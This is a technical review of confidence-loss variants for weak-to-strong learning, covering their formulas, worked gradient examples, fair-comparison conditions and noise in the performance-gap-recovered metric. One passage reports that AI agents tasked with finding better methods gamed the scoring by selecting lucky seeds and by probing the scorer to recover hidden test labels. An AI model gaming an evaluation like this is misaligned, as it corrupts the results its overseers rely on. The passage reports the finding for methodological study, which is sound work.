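# Adaptive and uncertainty-weighted confidence losses for weak-to-strong learning

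## The original confidence loss, the parts a variant can change, and how to compare them fairly

Weak-to-strong learning trains a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model. It is a form of learning from unreliable labels in which the model being trained could do the task better than the source of its labels. How much better it ends up doing depends partly on the loss function, the formula that scores each prediction during training and so determines how the model's parameters change. A confidence loss is a loss function that mixes the model's own current prediction into the label.

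In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed both the set-up and the first such loss. Developers steer today's AI systems largely through people's judgements of the outputs, and that method will fail once the outputs are too complicated for people to judge. To study this problem before anyone could experiment on a superhuman system, the researchers put a small model in the place of the human and measured what a large model could learn from it.

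The experiment takes three training runs. In the first, a small pretrained language model, the weak supervisor, learns a task from correct labels on half of a dataset. Its predictions on the other half are the weak labels. In the second, a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, learns from those weak labels. In the third, another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, and its test performance is the strong ceiling.

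Weak labels can be soft or hard. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, a soft label is a pair of probabilities, say 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. A hard label keeps only the more likely answer, B. Burns and colleagues used soft labels on 22 language datasets, which they converted to two-class problems, and hard labels on chess puzzles, where the label was the supervisor's most likely move. The supervisors' probabilities were generally well calibrated, so predictions made with a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. A soft label therefore carries information about where the supervisor is likely to be wrong.

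The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), for example, the small model GPT2-Large had an accuracy of 0.717 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and the larger Qwen-7B had a ceiling of 0.898. After training on the weak labels with no confidence term, Qwen-7B reached 0.808. It recovered 0.091 of the 0.181 gap, a PGR of 0.50.

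A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly, errors included, has a PGR of 0, so in weak-to-strong learning a perfect fit to the training labels is a failure. Ordinary training with unlimited data would produce that fit. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in practice. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell, in some cases well before it had gone through the data once.

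### The loss and its settings

The original confidence loss is an attempt to stop that slide. For an input x it reads

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's predicted probability, f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction hardened to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. For a prediction f and a target q over the classes k, it equals −Σ q_k log f_k, and it is smallest when the prediction matches the target. The mixing weight α sets the share of the student's own prediction, so at α = 0 the formula is plain cross-entropy on the weak labels.

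Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms collapse into one:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x))

The student therefore trains on a single label that blends the supervisor's answer with its own. Burns and colleagues note that this loss belongs to an older family of methods for learning from noisy labels or partly labelled data, in which a model's own predictions serve as extra labels.

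The method has three other settings, which later work has often changed or dropped. The first sets the threshold at the median prediction in each batch, rather than at a fixed 0.5, so that exactly half the batch hardens to each class. This suits datasets with equal numbers of both classes. The balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets but improved results significantly in a few, and the team saw negative results with confidence losses when they left it out or when the classes were very unequal. The second setting caps α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. The third is a warm-up that raises α linearly from 0 to the cap over the first 20% of training.

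The loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The gain shrank as the two models got closer in size. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence term than without it, and on some datasets the term had little effect or hurt performance. A comparison that uses only closely matched models therefore tests the original loss where the original results already showed no benefit.

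Some evidence suggests that the loss works for the intended reason. Students trained with it reproduced fewer of the supervisor's predictions, and the drop came mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. But blending the weak label with the student's own prediction helps only while that prediction contains something the weak label lacks. In one experiment, every prompt included the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain cross-entropy, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 under the confidence loss.

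### A worked example

Suppose the student gives class A a probability of 0.9 and the weak label gives it 0.3. The student computes its probability from a logit, an unbounded score that a fixed function maps to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is the prediction minus the target. If the gradient is positive, the training step lowers the logit for A, and a larger gradient lowers it more strongly.

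Under plain cross-entropy, the target is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Under the original confidence loss with α = 0.5 and a threshold below 0.9, the student's hardened prediction is 1, so the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 and the gradient falls to 0.25. With α at the higher cap of 0.75, the target would be 0.825 and the gradient 0.075.

The change in the target matters more than the change in gradient size. Training on this example alone for long enough with plain cross-entropy would lower the student's probability of A to 0.3 and flip its answer to B. With the mixed target, the probability would settle at 0.65 and the answer would stay A.

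Other combinations behave less obviously. The table uses α = 0.5 and assumes a threshold of 0.5.

| Student's probability for A | Weak label for A | Gradient, plain cross-entropy | Mixed target | Gradient, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 (hard label B) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
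| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the student barely leans towards A and the weak label leans fairly clearly towards B, but the gradient is negative, so training pushes the student further towards A. Hardening gives a prediction of 0.55 the same self-target as a prediction of 0.9, and since α is the same for every example, nothing else in the formula separates the two cases. Much of the later work on adaptive and uncertainty-weighted losses addresses this problem.

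Because the threshold depends on the batch, a confident prediction can harden to the opposite class. If most predictions in a batch are above 0.9, the median may be 0.92, and a prediction of 0.9 then hardens to 0. The target in the first row becomes 0.15 and the gradient 0.75, which pushes the student towards B more strongly than plain cross-entropy does. In a balanced dataset this is often the right correction, because a student that assigns nearly everything to A must be wrong about many of those examples.

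The same arithmetic shows what the warm-up is good for. With α at 0.5 and a fixed threshold of 0.5, an example that starts on the A side has a mixed target of at least 0.5 whatever the weak label is. Taken by itself, it can never cross over. If α stood at its cap from the first step, the untuned student's initial guesses would be largely frozen in place. During the warm-up the weak labels dominate, so by the time the self-target carries its full weight they have already shaped which side each example is on. (In real training all examples share the same parameters and the threshold moves, so the freezing is a tendency and nothing stricter.)

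### The parts a variant can change

A slightly more general formula has room for most of the later proposals:

L(x) = r(x) · [ (1 − β(x)) · D(f, f_w) + β(x) · CE(f, s) ]

The original loss is the special case in which r(x) is 1, β(x) is the same α for every example, D is ordinary cross-entropy, and s is the student's hardened prediction. A variant can change any of these.

The mixing weight β(x) is the most direct part for a variant to change. The adaptive confidence loss for vision models computes β(x) separately for each example, based on how well the student's current prediction fits its own hardened class and how well it fits the weak label.

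The self-target s can also be the student's unhardened probabilities, which turns the second term into a penalty on uncertain predictions. Burns and colleagues also tried a target that multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. In the running example, the products are 0.27 for A and 0.07 for B, which rescale to a target of about 0.79 for A. This target depends on how confident both predictions are, whereas the hardened blend does not. In what the team describes as preliminary experiments, it beat plain cross-entropy on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss.

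The main way to change D, the measure of distance between the student and the weak label, is to reverse it so that the student's distribution serves as the target. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes two alternatives among its baselines, a reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence and the symmetrical Jensen–Shannon divergence. Evidential losses also change the student's output from a single set of class probabilities to a distribution over such sets. The version in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* keeps the rest of the original design, including the shared mixing weight and the hardened self-target.

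The last part is r(x), which scales an example's whole contribution. It can be a reliability weight, an estimate of the probability that the weak label is correct. If it takes only the values 0 and 1, the method is filtering. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) treats weak-to-strong learning as mainly a problem of selecting training data, and scores every weak label to do so. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, instead tried training only on examples where the student's prediction was still uncertain.

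Changing r(x) or β(x) can soften the effect of a doubtful label, but only β(x) changes the target the student is trained towards. In the example, a reliability weight of 0.5 on plain cross-entropy cuts the gradient from 0.6 to 0.3, close to the 0.25 of the confidence loss. The target is still 0.3, so the student moves towards the supervisor's answer more slowly but still reaches it if no other example interferes. Weighting works by giving reliable examples more influence than doubtful ones over the parameters they share. Mixing can change the target even when the dataset has only one example.

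Some methods change two parts at once. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a loss that switches between ordinary and reversed cross-entropy depending on the confidence of the weak label, so it changes the distance measure and also makes it depend on the example. If such a loss performs better, finding out which change helped requires a further run that applies reversed cross-entropy to every example.

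### Conditions of a fair comparison

A new loss can come out ahead for reasons unrelated to its formula, such as differences in the weak labels. These differences can affect results even when the supervisors are equally accurate. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate, but placed the errors differently: on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, on examples where the strong ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied wildly between the sets. The student easily overcomes random errors because it finds no pattern in them to learn, but it soon reproduces errors that follow a simple pattern. A fair comparison therefore needs identical weak labels for every loss, in the same soft or hard form.

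A fair comparison also needs the same number of supervisors for each loss. In the SciQ experiments of *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong*, a simple method that trains on several supervisors' labels at once used the original confidence term unchanged, and had a PGR of 0.661 with three supervisors and 0.754 with five. The two extra supervisors were also the two most accurate, so the number of supervisors doesn't fully explain the increase. Adding supervisors also changes the measure itself, because the reported PGR is an average over all of them. A student accuracy of 0.853 gives a PGR of 0.77 against the first three and just under 0.76 against all five.

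Tuning is harder to equalise, since papers seldom report how much of it each method received. The original paper states that the alternatives were not tuned optimally, so its ranking of the confidence loss above the product and entropy versions is provisional. The imbalance was large in a more recent paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to search for better training methods. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods as baselines, while the agents had 800 hours in total. Such a result is good evidence about what the search can find, but weak evidence that any one formula is better than a baseline tuned for the same number of hours.

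Part of the advantage of heavy tuning is luck. If ten settings are equally good and each measured accuracy carries a random error of one point, the best of the ten will on average look 1.5 points better than it is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* reports the best of several settings for both the original loss and its rivals, which inflates their results by similar amounts if each loss gets the same number of attempts.

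The score used to choose the best setting must not come from correct labels for the target task, because those labels do not exist in the situation the set-up imitates. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the point of highest accuracy on correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than a stopping rule based on weak labels. They call this cheating and do not count it as a method. When the gap between the models was large, it added about 15 points for plain cross-entropy but about 5 for the confidence loss, which already suffers less from late overfitting. A study that stops every run this way would therefore understate the confidence loss's advantage by about 10 points.

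The original experiments show one workable compromise. The team used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, tuned only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, and set aside GPT-4 and the other datasets. They acknowledged that they looked at correct labels many times while developing their methods. Wen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to pick lucky random seeds, and others recovered hidden test labels by changing the answer to one question and checking whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues concluded that methods found this way need a test on entirely new datasets.

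A fair comparison also needs two baselines, plain cross-entropy and the full original confidence loss. The first shows whether the new loss helps at all, which it may not, since the original loss did slightly worse than plain training for small students. The second shows whether the new idea adds anything to the original loss.

Several different losses go by the name "confidence loss". The code released with OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) includes a notice that its settings do not exactly match the paper's. By default, it caps the mixing weight at 0.5 and uses a warm-up that covers 10% of training. The weight rises gradually to only 0.05, then jumps to 0.5 in a single step. The code bases the threshold on the average weak label in the batch instead of the median prediction. EleutherAI used a fixed α of 0.5 and set the threshold at the median of the latest 32 predictions.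 *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* describes a hardened prediction that becomes one-hot above a certain confidence level, and does not mention balancing the batch.

These choices are all reasonable, and some follow from the hardware or the data. But if a variant beats one of these implementations, the result applies only to that implementation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) ran the original developers' code for both the original and the adaptive loss. This avoids doubts about whether a reimplementation is faithful to that code, but the comparison still includes any differences between the code and the paper describing each method.

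Finally, some methods use correct labels that the baselines don't. The basic set-up already uses correct labels to train the weak supervisor, and a method that estimates the reliability of weak labels may need more of them to learn or calibrate its estimates. That is legitimate if the paper declares it, but the extra labels could also be used to choose α or added to the student's training data. The baseline should be allowed to use the same labels in these ways.

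### Noise in the performance gap recovered

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, so the smaller the gap, the more it magnifies any error in the student's measured accuracy. With an 8-point gap, a 1-point error in accuracy moves PGR by 0.125. Errors of that size are ordinary. If a student's true accuracy is 85%, measuring it on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone, before any variation between training runs.

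The supervisor and ceiling accuracies are also measured with error. If they and the student accuracy each have an independent error of 1 point and the true PGR is 0.5, the combined error in PGR is about 0.15. When two losses share the same supervisor and ceiling, the error from those two measurements largely cancels, because the difference between the PGRs is the difference in student accuracy divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. This is another reason to use a common set-up, and it makes PGRs from different papers risky to compare. Papers may also use different metrics. EleutherAI computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure, while the original paper used accuracy.

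PGR can be much noisier in real results than the 8-point example suggests. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* also tests models on picking out details such as restaurant names from transcribed commands, scored from 0 to 1. With GPT2-Large as the supervisor, the gap was 0.088, so a spread of 0.011 in the student's score over three runs without the confidence term became a spread of 0.125 in PGR. With OPT-1.3B as the supervisor, the gap was 0.083 and the students' scores varied by 0.059. The resulting PGR was −0.066 with a standard deviation of 0.715, which is compatible with almost any true value.

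Taking the mean of the ratios across datasets does not fix this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a ratio of the same form to score probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. One probing method had values between 0.48 and 0.96 on nine datasets, −1.78 on a tenth and −7.01 on an eleventh, where floor and ceiling nearly coincided. The mean of the eleven is −0.23. The paper instead averages the underlying scores first and takes the ratio once, which gives 0.66. A median, which Burns and colleagues report across their language tasks, also resists such outliers. OpenAI's plotting code also leaves out model pairs in which the supervisor beats the ceiling. That rule cannot favour one loss over another, because it depends only on the supervisor and the ceiling.

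Results also vary between training runs, so a fair comparison uses several random seeds and a paired test. For each dataset and seed, one computes the difference in performance between two students trained with the same weak labels and seed but different losses, then tests whether these differences centre on zero. Pairing removes the large variation between easy and hard datasets, which would otherwise hide the effect of the loss. EleutherAI ran two paired tests over 21 datasets, a t-test on the mean difference and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to a single extreme value.

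Three seeds on one dataset, a common design, give such a test very little power. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 accuracy point, the average advantage must be about 2.5 points to be significant in a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. With an 8-point gap, that is a PGR difference of 0.31. With 21 datasets and the same standard deviation, the required average advantage falls to less than half a point.

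## Analysis: how the adaptive loss for vision models sets its per-example weight

The original confidence loss uses the same α for every example, so it gives a student's faint preference as much weight as a near-certain prediction. Four years before Burns and colleagues proposed this loss, researchers working on mislabelled image datasets had built one that sets the weight separately for each example.

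### Dynamic bootstrapping

In this literature, bootstrapping means mixing a model's own prediction into a label that may be wrong. A 2015 version by Reed and colleagues gave the prediction a fixed share of the target, 0.2 if it was hardened to one class and 0.05 if it was left as probabilities. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, made the share depend on the example. Their method, dynamic bootstrapping, relies on wrongly labelled examples having higher losses for a while, because a network trained on a mixture of right and wrong labels tends to fit the right ones first.

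To turn a loss into a probability, the method fits two overlapping curves to the losses of the whole training set after every epoch (one full pass through the data). One curve stands for examples with right labels and the other for examples with wrong labels. Both are beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The more familiar normal distribution fits worse, because the losses of correctly labelled examples pile up near zero. The procedure needs no list of known errors. It alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each curve and refitting the curves to those estimates, for at most ten rounds. Bayes' rule then gives the weight for example i:

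w_i = λ_wrong · p(ℓ_i | wrong) / [λ_right · p(ℓ_i | right) + λ_wrong · p(ℓ_i | wrong)]

Here ℓ_i is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the given label, and each λ is the estimated share of the dataset under that curve. If half the labels are wrong, and a loss of some size is nine times as common among the wrong ones, an example with that loss gets a weight of 0.9. The training loss is

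L = −Σ_i Σ_k [(1 − w_i) · y_ik + w_i · z_ik] · log h_ik

where y is the given label, z the network's hardened prediction and h its predicted probabilities. This is the mixed-target form of the original confidence loss with w_i in place of α. The worse a label fits the network's current beliefs, the more the network trains on its own answer.

Arazo and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones. With the fixed weight of 0.2, accuracy peaked at 68.0% and fell to 25.7% by the end of training. With the dynamic weight, it peaked at 71.7% and ended at 64.2%. Most of the benefit came from preventing a late decline, which is also the purpose of the original confidence loss. On clean labels, the dynamic weight lowered final accuracy by about a point.

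The method doesn't transfer easily to weak-to-strong learning. A weak supervisor's errors often have a pattern, unlike randomly redrawn labels. The closest test was on Clothing1M, a dataset whose real labelling errors mostly confuse similar-looking garments. A pretrained network fitted the wrong labels there within one epoch of fine-tuning, which left little difference in loss for the two curves to capture. Timing is another obstacle. In their comparisons with other methods, Arazo and colleagues switched on bootstrapping about a third of the way through a 300-epoch run, but some students in the original weak-to-strong experiments were getting worse before the end of their first epoch.

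### The AdaptConf weight and its closed form

The adaptive confidence loss, or AdaptConf, needs no statistics from the rest of the dataset. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed it for image models in *Vision Superalignment*. The mixed target combines the weak label with the student's own hardened prediction, and either can be wrong. Since nobody can check directly which is right, they suggest using confidence to choose between them. They measure confidence by the distance between the student's probabilities and its hardened prediction. For example, if the student gives its top class a probability of 0.95, that is close to the hard label of 1, which they take as a sign that the student is confident.

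The loss has the same two terms as the original, with a weight β(x) for each image x:

L(x) = (1 − β(x)) · CE(f, f_w) + β(x) · CE(f, f̂)

β(x) = exp(CE(f, f̂)) / [exp(CE(f, f̂)) + exp(CE(f, f̂_w))]

The student's probabilities are f, and the weak supervisor's are f_w. A hat marks a hard label, so f̂ is the student's most likely class and f̂_w is the supervisor's. The formula omits the original loss's median threshold and warm-up.

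The exponentials cancel the logarithms inside the cross-entropies. The cross-entropy between f and a hard label is −log p, where p is the student's probability for the labelled class, so its exponential is 1/p. Write p_own for the student's probability for its own top class and p_weak for its probability for the supervisor's top class. Then

β = (1/p_own) / (1/p_own + 1/p_weak) = p_weak / (p_own + p_weak)

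If the two hard labels agree, p_own and p_weak are equal and the weight β is 0.5. If they disagree, p_weak cannot exceed p_own, because p_own is the student's highest probability. β is therefore never above 0.5, and it falls towards zero as the student becomes more confident that the supervisor's answer is wrong.

When the labels agree, β is 0.5 whether the student's confidence is 0.55 or 0.99. The weight uses only the supervisor's top class, so the supervisor's confidence doesn't affect it, though that confidence still matters in the first term of the loss, which uses the full soft label. When the labels disagree, β depends on the probability the student gives the supervisor's class as well as the probability it gives its own. For example, suppose the student gives its own class 0.4 in a task with many classes. If it gives the supervisor's class 0.35, β is 0.47, but if it gives that class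 0.01, β is 0.02.

AdaptConf matches the original confidence loss at α = 0.5 on examples where student and supervisor agree, except that it has no threshold. On other examples, it is closer to plain cross-entropy. The two losses are similar, so their performance should differ only slightly. AdaptConf was usually a few tenths of a percentage point ahead in its developers' image tests, but slightly behind on ImageNet in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, with 67.88% against 68.26%.

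### The temperature

Guo and colleagues describe AdaptConf as free of the hand-tuned α, but they give it a different setting, a temperature T. A classifier turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Dividing the logits by T first makes the probabilities more even if T is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. Applied to the weight, this gives

β = 1 / (1 + exp((z_own − z_weak) / T))

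where z_own and z_weak are the student's logits for the two classes. The weight depends only on the gap between them, measured in units of T.

In the running two-class example, the student gives class A a probability of 0.9 and the soft weak label gives it 0.3, so the labels disagree and p_weak is 0.1. β is 0.1 at T = 1, rises to 0.25 at T = 2 and 0.43 at T = 8, and falls to 0.01 at T = 0.5. A very high temperature thus reproduces the original loss at α = 0.5. A very low temperature applies plain cross-entropy to every example where the labels disagree, but leaves the weight at 0.5 where they agree.

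Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated less when they varied T from 0.1 to 8 in AdaptConf than when they varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the original loss. Part of this robustness is built into the formula. Changing α changes the target of every example, whereas changing T does not affect β when student and supervisor agree, and can only move it between 0 and 0.5 when they disagree. (Guo and colleagues describe T as acting inside the cross-entropies generally, so it may also alter the two main terms of the loss.) A fairer test of sensitivity would compare settings that change the average weight by the same amount.

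### The sign of the exponents

The formula contradicts the reasoning behind it. A student that is sure of its answer has a small CE(f, f̂), and with positive exponents a small cross-entropy gives a small β. Its own prediction then counts for less in the target, although the stated aim is to let the student prioritise its own predictions when it is confident. Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would remove the contradiction. The weight would become

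β = p_own / (p_own + p_weak)

which is still 0.5 when the labels agree but rises towards 1 as the student disagrees more confidently. That is also the direction of dynamic bootstrapping, where a poorly fitting label shifts weight to the model's own prediction.

In the running example, the printed formula gives a β of 0.1, a target of 0.37 for class A and a gradient of 0.53. The training step therefore pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer almost as hard as plain cross-entropy, whose gradient is 0.60. With the signs reversed, β is 0.9, the target is 0.93 and the gradient is about −0.03, which pushes the student slightly away from the supervisor. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gave a target of about 0.79. This is the correct way to combine two calibrated predictions if their errors are independent and both classes are equally common. The original loss's target of 0.65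 is about 0.14 below that value, the reversed version of AdaptConf is about 0.14 above it, and the printed version is about 0.42 below it.

The table shows the gradient in four cases, treating β as a constant at each step.

| Student's probability for A | Weak label for A | Original loss, α = 0.5 | AdaptConf as printed | AdaptConf, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
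| 0.90 | 0 (hard label B) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.065 | −0.135 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The printed formula protects the student's answer more than a single training step shows. As training lowers the student's probability for A, β rises, and the target rises with it. If p is the student's probability for A and q is the weak label's, and the two are on opposite sides of one half, the target is pq + 1 − p. The gradient is then p(2 − q) − 1, which reaches zero at p = 1/(2 − q). With q = 0.3, an example trained by itself settles at 0.59. The student keeps answer A, but with less confidence than the 0.65 it would have under the original loss. Because 0.59 is close to one half, other examples could easily push the prediction below it.

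With reversed signs, the gradient is −(1 − p)q, which is never positive. Even a slight initial preference for A grows towards certainty, and the weak label can correct it only through its effect on other examples. If the weak label is hard, q is 0 and the gradient vanishes. Two-class disagreements then contribute nothing to training, as they would under a filter that kept only the weak labels that already matched the student's predictions.

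The weighting rule is coherent with either sign of exponent. With positive exponents, the loss approximates the larger of the two cross-entropies, so training concentrates on the label the student fits worse and ends in a compromise between the two labels. With negative exponents, the loss approximates the smaller cross-entropy, so training reinforces the label the student already fits better.

A counting argument supports the second rule, at least late in training. In a two-class task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If the student is 9 points more accurate than its supervisor and they disagree on 20% of examples, the student is right and the supervisor wrong on 14.5% of all examples, and the reverse holds on 5.5%. Once the student is more accurate than its supervisor, it is therefore right in most disagreements, which are the cases where the printed formula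 keeps the student's share of the target below one half.

Early in training, however, the student may be less accurate than the teacher, and giving more weight to the student's predictions when the two disagree can badly harm training. Arazo and colleagues had this problem when they combined dynamic bootstrapping with mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images. At high noise levels, most of the targets came from the network's own predictions, which pushed it toward assigning every image to the same class. They added a penalty that keeps the average prediction spread evenly over the classes. The batch median in the original confidence loss has a similar effect, but AdaptConf's formula has nothing comparable. If the developers did intend the reversed sign, a warm-up or a balancing term would matter more than it does with the printed sign.

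Guo and colleagues also plotted β on CIFAR-100 validation images at four stages of training. The share of images at exactly 0.5 grew, which they interpret as the student improving and coming into line with the supervisor's correct classifications. But the closed form gives β = 0.5 whenever the two models choose the same class, right or wrong, so a student learning to copy its supervisor's mistakes would produce the same growth. The growth would also appear under either sign. Only the images where the models disagree can distinguish the two signs, because their weights lie below 0.5 under the printed formula and above it under the reversed one. In discussing the plot, Guo and colleagues cover only the images at 0.5.

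Positive exponents also appear in a later paper that builds on AdaptConf. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) trains a model to judge which of two videos looks better, using labels from weaker models. Its second loss term is the average entropy of the student's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, and the weight on that term is

exp(L_conf/T) / [exp(L_conf/T) + exp(L_CE/T)]

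where L_conf is the entropy and L_CE the cross-entropy against the weak labels. A warm-up multiplies the weight by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over the first 10% of training, while T falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose the entropy is 0.1 and the cross-entropy 0.5, so that the student is fairly sure and often in disagreement. The formula gives a weight of 0.31 at the starting temperature and 0.02 at the final one. By the end of the warm-up, a confident student that disagrees with its labels is training on almost nothing but those labels. The stated purpose is again to balance the weak labels against the model's own confidence. This second case makes a simple misprint somewhat less likely, though the later developers may have carried the sign over from AdaptConf without examining it.

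The contradiction is certain only for the printed formula. The code that Guo and colleagues released may use the opposite sign, just as OpenAI's code for the original loss differs from its paper. Guo and colleagues also list a "threshold" of 8, 0.25 or 0.5 for some tasks in their appendix, but the formula has no threshold, so it doesn't fully describe what they ran. Their accuracy results don't show which sign they used, since both could produce a gain of a few tenths of a point. Training two students on identical weak labels, one with each sign, would show which rule is better.

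### Gradients through the weight

The gradients in the table rest on the assumption that β is a constant at each step. But β is itself a function of the student's probabilities, and standard training software will differentiate through it unless the programmer blocks this. Guo and colleagues do not specify which they did. If gradients do flow through β, the training step also changes the weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the two-class case with a disagreement, the printed formula's gradient gains an extra term:

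(1 − q) · p(1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p))

In the running example, this raises the gradient from 0.53 to 0.67, so AdaptConf pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer harder than plain cross-entropy does. The resting point moves from 0.59 to 0.56, even closer to where the student would change its answer. With reversed signs, the extra term is negative, and the gradient goes from −0.03 to −0.17. In that version, a hard weak label no longer removes a disagreement from training. The student's probability of 0.9 for A now has a gradient of −0.20, which pushes it further from the label.

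## Analysis: soft self-targets and reversed losses as implicit uncertainty weights

AdaptConf computes a weight for every example. Other losses have no explicit weight, but their gradients still depend on how sure the student or the supervisor is. Leaving the student's own prediction soft can have this effect, and so can swapping the two distributions in the cross-entropy.

### Soft self-targets

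Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, tested bootstrapping with hardened and soft self-targets on images with wrong or missing labels. In a two-class task, soft bootstrapping trains the student towards (1 − α)q + αp, where p is the student's probability for class A and q is the weak label's.

The effect depends on a programming detail. If the software treats the target as a constant at each step, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

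p − [(1 − α)q + αp] = (1 − α)(p − q)

This is the plain cross-entropy gradient scaled down. The student still ends up at q, but more slowly, and an optimiser such as Adam undoes most of the slowing because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

If the software instead differentiates through the target, the self-target term becomes the entropy of the student's prediction, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Minimising it makes the student more certain. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)), is −z p(1 − p). EleutherAI wrote the soft self-target in this form and tested it as an alternative to the original confidence loss.

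Reed and colleagues' description fits both versions. They compare training to alternating between estimating targets and fitting them, which implies constant targets. But they also equate soft bootstrapping with an entropy penalty, which is correct only if gradients flow through the target. In facial expression recognition, the soft form raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.6%, and the hard form raised it to 86.8%. In detecting people in photographs where many people had no label, the soft form raised average precision from 30.9% to 43.6%, and the hard form raised it to 44.6%. A smaller gradient alone is unlikely to explain the soft form's gain of almost 13 points, so gradients probably flowed through the target in the detection experiment.

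The entropy penalty treats weak and strong preferences differently from a hardened target. Before multiplying by α, a hardened target pulls the student towards A with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.55, this pull is 0.45, compared with about 0.05 for the entropy penalty. At p = 0.9, the entropy penalty has the stronger pull, at about 0.20 compared with 0.10 for the hardened target. The entropy penalty's pull peaks at 0.22 near p = 0.82 and falls to zero as p approaches 1.

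This corrects the oddest behaviour of the original loss, which at α = 0.5 pushes a student at 0.55 further towards A even though the weak label is 0.3. The entropy version has a gradient of +0.10 there, which moves the student towards the weak label, the more confident of the two predictions.

But the entropy version can also fail to protect a confident student's answer. In the running example, with p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and α = 0.5, its gradient is 0.20, slightly below the original loss's 0.25. If the student trains on that example alone, it keeps answer A under the original loss. Under the entropy version, its prediction falls to about 0.10, which makes it more certain of B than the supervisor was. This happens because once the prediction falls below 0.5, the penalty on uncertainty pushes it further towards B.

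With α raised to 0.75, however, a student that starts above about 0.60 keeps answer A and settles near 0.90, while one that starts below that switches to B. With a large enough mixing weight, the entropy version therefore preserves firm preferences and lets the weak label overturn slight ones, as a per-example weight is meant to do.

Reed and colleagues also described targets between soft and hard, computed by first multiplying the student's logits by a number T. T = 1 gives the soft target and infinite T gives the hard one, and they tested only these two cases. At T = 2, with the target held constant, the pull is 0.05 at p = 0.55 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. A mildly sharpened target therefore also gives faint preferences little weight, and it works without gradients flowing through the target. For T just above 1, its pull is approximately (T − 1) · z p(1 − p), a scaled-down version of the entropy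 pull.

### Reversed losses

Reverse cross-entropy takes the student's prediction as the target and the weak label as the prediction:

RCE = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is reverse cross-entropy (RCE) minus the student's entropy, or RCE − H(p). In the ordinary direction, the corresponding subtraction does not affect training, because the entropy of a weak label is constant. In the reverse direction it does, because the student's entropy changes during training, so using RCE adds the entropy penalty described above to reverse KL.

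The appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* derives the gradients of both losses with respect to the student's probability. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts them to gradients with respect to the logit. With z_w = log(q/(1 − q)) for the weak label's logit, they are

reverse cross-entropy: −z_w p(1 − p)

reverse KL: (z − z_w) p(1 − p)

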